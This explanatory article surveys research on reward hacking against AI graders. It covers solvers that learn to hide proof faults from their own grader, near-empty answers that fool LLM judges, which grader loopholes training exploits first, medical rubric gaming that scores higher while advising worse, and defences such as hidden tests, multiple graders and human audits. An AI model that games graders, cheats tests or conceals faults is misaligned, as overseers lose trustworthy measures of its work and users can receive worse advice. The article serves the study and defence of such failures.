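Proof-writing systems often pair a solver, which writes a proof, with a grader, which lists its faults. The solver revises the proof until the grader accepts it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* describes how this process can end in a "cognitive well", where both rate a deeply flawed proof as essentially correct. The grader is usually the same model as the solver and may have the same blind spots, and its feedback shows the solver which faults to hide.

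For 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems, an earlier system by Huang and Yang produced a solution that its own grader marked 7 out of 7 in five separate gradings. An outside grader with a reference solution judged most of these solutions completely wrong. In a later run, the system's grader accepted a text with an explicit statement that no complete solution had been found. A grader that checks only whether each statement is justified could make this mistake, because a text can be true throughout and still not solve the problem.

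The proposed remedy takes the doubtful claims out of the proof:

1. A model lists the claims that the proof depends on but hasn't established.
2. Fresh copies of the solver try to prove each claim and, separately, its opposite, without seeing the original proof.
3. If a copy proves either one, later attempts at the whole problem can use the result.

A proof that Submission B works would depend on the claim that words with equal sums contain the same letters. A reader who has just followed the argument may accept that claim without thinking. A solver told to prove that it fails needs only one counterexample, such as "ad" and "bc".

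With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the 30 problems. Without the separate claims, it scored 34.3%, even though it was allowed as much compute on every problem as the full system used on its hardest. An automatic grader with reference solutions produced these scores. Human experts who didn't know the automatic marks graded one full run from each of two Gemini models, and their marks were consistent with the grader's.

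The system's grader is also deliberately strict. On 1,000 proofs with human marks, it wrongly accepted 17.2% of the inadequate ones, compared with 31.7% for Google's ProofAutoGrader. But it rejected 26.1% of the good proofs, while ProofAutoGrader rejected 6.2%. The system's grader also matched human marks less closely, partly because it had no reference solution. The strictness suits this system because a wrongly rejected proof gets another round of work, whereas a student with only one attempt would lose the marks.

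### Near-empty answers that earned credit

Some graders have accepted answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and began to write only a few opening words. The model grader kept marking these fragments as correct, even though it had the correct answer for comparison. The researchers then tested other graders with ten near-empty answers, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase that announces a solution without giving one.

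The table shows how often six graders accepted them on one collection of questions from many subjects.

| Grader | Average of the ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zhao and colleagues retrained a grader on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 model-written solutions, each cut to its first sentence and labelled wrong. The 7-billion-parameter grader then accepted almost none of the near-empty answers. It also agreed closely with human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.90), so it had not simply learned to reject everything. A larger retrained version still accepted one of the near-empty answers 5.1% of the time on another set of questions. Asking a grader to reason first or taking a majority vote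 didn't reliably help.

These graders are old, and newer ones may have fewer or different flaws. The retraining also shows only that a grader can learn to reject one kind of empty answer, which is much easier than rejecting a long, wrong argument.

### Which flaws training finds

A flaw in a grader does no harm in training until the model produces an answer that benefits from it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the model produces each kind of answer by how often the grader wrongly accepts it. Suppose the model writes 256 answers at each training step. If the grader accepts an empty answer 90% of the time, but the model writes it only once in 10,000 answers, the model gets a reward for it about once every 43 steps. An answer that the grader accepts 60% of the time and the model writes once in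 100 gets about 1.5 rewards per step, so training reinforces it much sooner.

In all 12 main runs where a model exploited a flaw, the first flaw it exploited had the highest product, but in only six did that flaw also have the highest acceptance rate. Training a grader to be more accurate didn't necessarily make it safer. One specialised grader was right more often than the model it was trained from (97.9% against 93.3%), but models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original.

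All the exploitation happened on hard problems. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the others:

relative reward = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

An answer gets a relative reward of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight that the grader accepts, but only 0.54 if it is one of six accepted. On a problem the model can't solve, an empty answer that the grader happens to accept may be the only success in its group, so training strongly reinforces it. The danger is greatest on problems the solver can't solve honestly, as in the example of repeated attempts.

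The experiment involved one small model, which Lyu and colleagues had first taught to produce the empty answers. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers were of the kinds they studied, and the model exploited no flaws in 300 steps of training. Their results help predict which flaw a model will exploit, but not how often models exploit flaws in ordinary training.

### Rewarding a rubric score

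Developers also train models on tasks with no answer key, such as giving medical advice. A model grader checks each answer against a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward is the share of the total weight the answer earns. As before, training then makes the higher-scoring answers to each question more likely.

Training with rubrics can produce real improvements. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports gains in medicine and science, including on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that aren't graded with rubrics. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests a system that searches for documents and writes answers. Two graders from different model families, neither of which saw the rubric, preferred every rubric-trained version of the system to a version rewarded only for its searches.

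Part of a gain in scores can still be specific to the grader used in training. In an experiment reported in *Autorubric*, training raised that grader's average score on 81 prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. An independent grader's average rose from 0.772 to 0.795, a bit more than half as much. With so few prompts and freshly generated answers, the difference between the two gains could be partly chance.

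*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that the subject also affected the results. It trained separate models on rubrics in four fields, then had two graders compare the trained models' answers with the untrained model's without seeing any rubric. The table shows how often each grader preferred the untrained model's answers.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
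| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Training clearly improved writing, but in medicine both graders preferred the untrained model. The graders disagreed so much about science that using either one alone would have made the result look more certain than it was.

The medical model's score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by doctors, which measure whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient. Told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria. A model applied the criteria, so the scores aren't direct evidence of harm to patients.

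The likely cause was visible in the rubric scores before training. The score rose by 7.3 points when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to mention a relevant item without analysing it, but fell by only 0.9 points when they deleted the most important advice. The rubric added up many separate criteria, so easy additions could make up for a missing decision.

A stronger grader reduces gaming but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three models on a separate panel rejected. In medicine, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both graders made similar mistakes,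 such as giving credit for a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part.

Even with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Model graders often favour longer answers, which makes the panel's preference for the untrained model's shorter answers more convincing. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% depended on whether it was correct or avoided a fault.

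A rising total score can also hide a decline in one aspect of quality. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into separate aspects and found that some got worse while the total improved. Reporting a score for each aspect would reveal this, but not a decline in something the rubric leaves out.

### Defences and the sound work they reject

The defences differ both in how well researchers have tested them and in how much good work they sacrifice.

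| Defence | Evidence that it helps | Cost in sound work |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Passes on impossible tasks fell to near zero | Fewer passes on the ordinary tasks too |
| Several graders that must all agree | In Grayzel's test, unsound proofs fell from about a quarter of those accepted to one in seven | 22% of sound proofs rejected, against 9% for a majority vote |
| Grouped criteria that must all hold | Medical answers scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, against 26.0 | Not measured |
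| Human audits of high scorers | Found wrong solutions that automatic graders had accepted, but no controlled trial | Depends on the auditors; METR's maintainers rejected 32% of human changes that projects had already merged |

Hiding the tests has the clearest effect on cheating. It also removes information an honest programmer would use, which probably explains why models do worse on ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models read but not edit the tests restored honest performance, although models could still write code to fit a particular test. Hidden tests can also be too strict. In the Django study, the strengthened tests rejected about a fifth of the sound changes.

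A separate grader works best as a final check whose verdict the solver never sees. In the earlier example, twenty tries left 32 unsound solutions among 82 accepted. Suppose a second grader checked those 82 once and wrongly accepted 5% of unsound solutions, independently of the first grader's errors. About 1.6 unsound solutions would get through, or 3% of the accepted work. If the solver could instead keep trying until both graders accepted, the unsound share would be nearly 5%, and probably higher if the solver learned from the second grader's rejections. If the second grader also rejected one in ten sound solutions, the final check would discard five of the 50 sound ones.

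Developers can also use a separate grader to decide when to stop training. In Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger grader's score for a medical model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. Stopping at the peak would have rejected no sound work. The stronger grader cost about 20 times as much, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks. They also tried leaving out a random half of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no criterion always counted toward the score. This raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still fell from their peaks, but less steeply.

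There is direct but limited evidence that gated criteria help. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped the medical criteria so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it and avoided a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. This recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost on the doctors' criteria. But allowing partial credit within each group worked about as well (36.3), as did asking the grader for one overall score based on the original list of criteria (36.7). The benefit seems to come from not giving credit for each criterion separately, rather than from the all-or-nothing rule. A related proposal, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), reduces credit for a criterion when the answer fails something that criterion depends on.

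If a grader wrongly fails a sound answer on one criterion in an all-or-nothing group, the answer loses the credit for the whole group. Developers can tolerate some of these losses in training, where a model writes many answers and no single one matters much, but they are harder to justify in an exam.

Model graders can help choose what humans should audit, but they miss a lot of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read records of known cheating, the models detected 86% to 89% of it on contest problems and 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Some of the cheating they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with an older version.

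Human audits should therefore include a random sample of accepted work as well as the highest-scoring work. If 39% of accepted work were unsound, as after twenty tries in the example, a random sample of ten would contain at least one unsound piece more than 99% of the time. If 4.8% were unsound, the sample would contain no unsound pieces about 61% of the time. Reading ten pieces carefully can therefore reveal a badly gamed grader, but ten is too few to show that a grader is working well.
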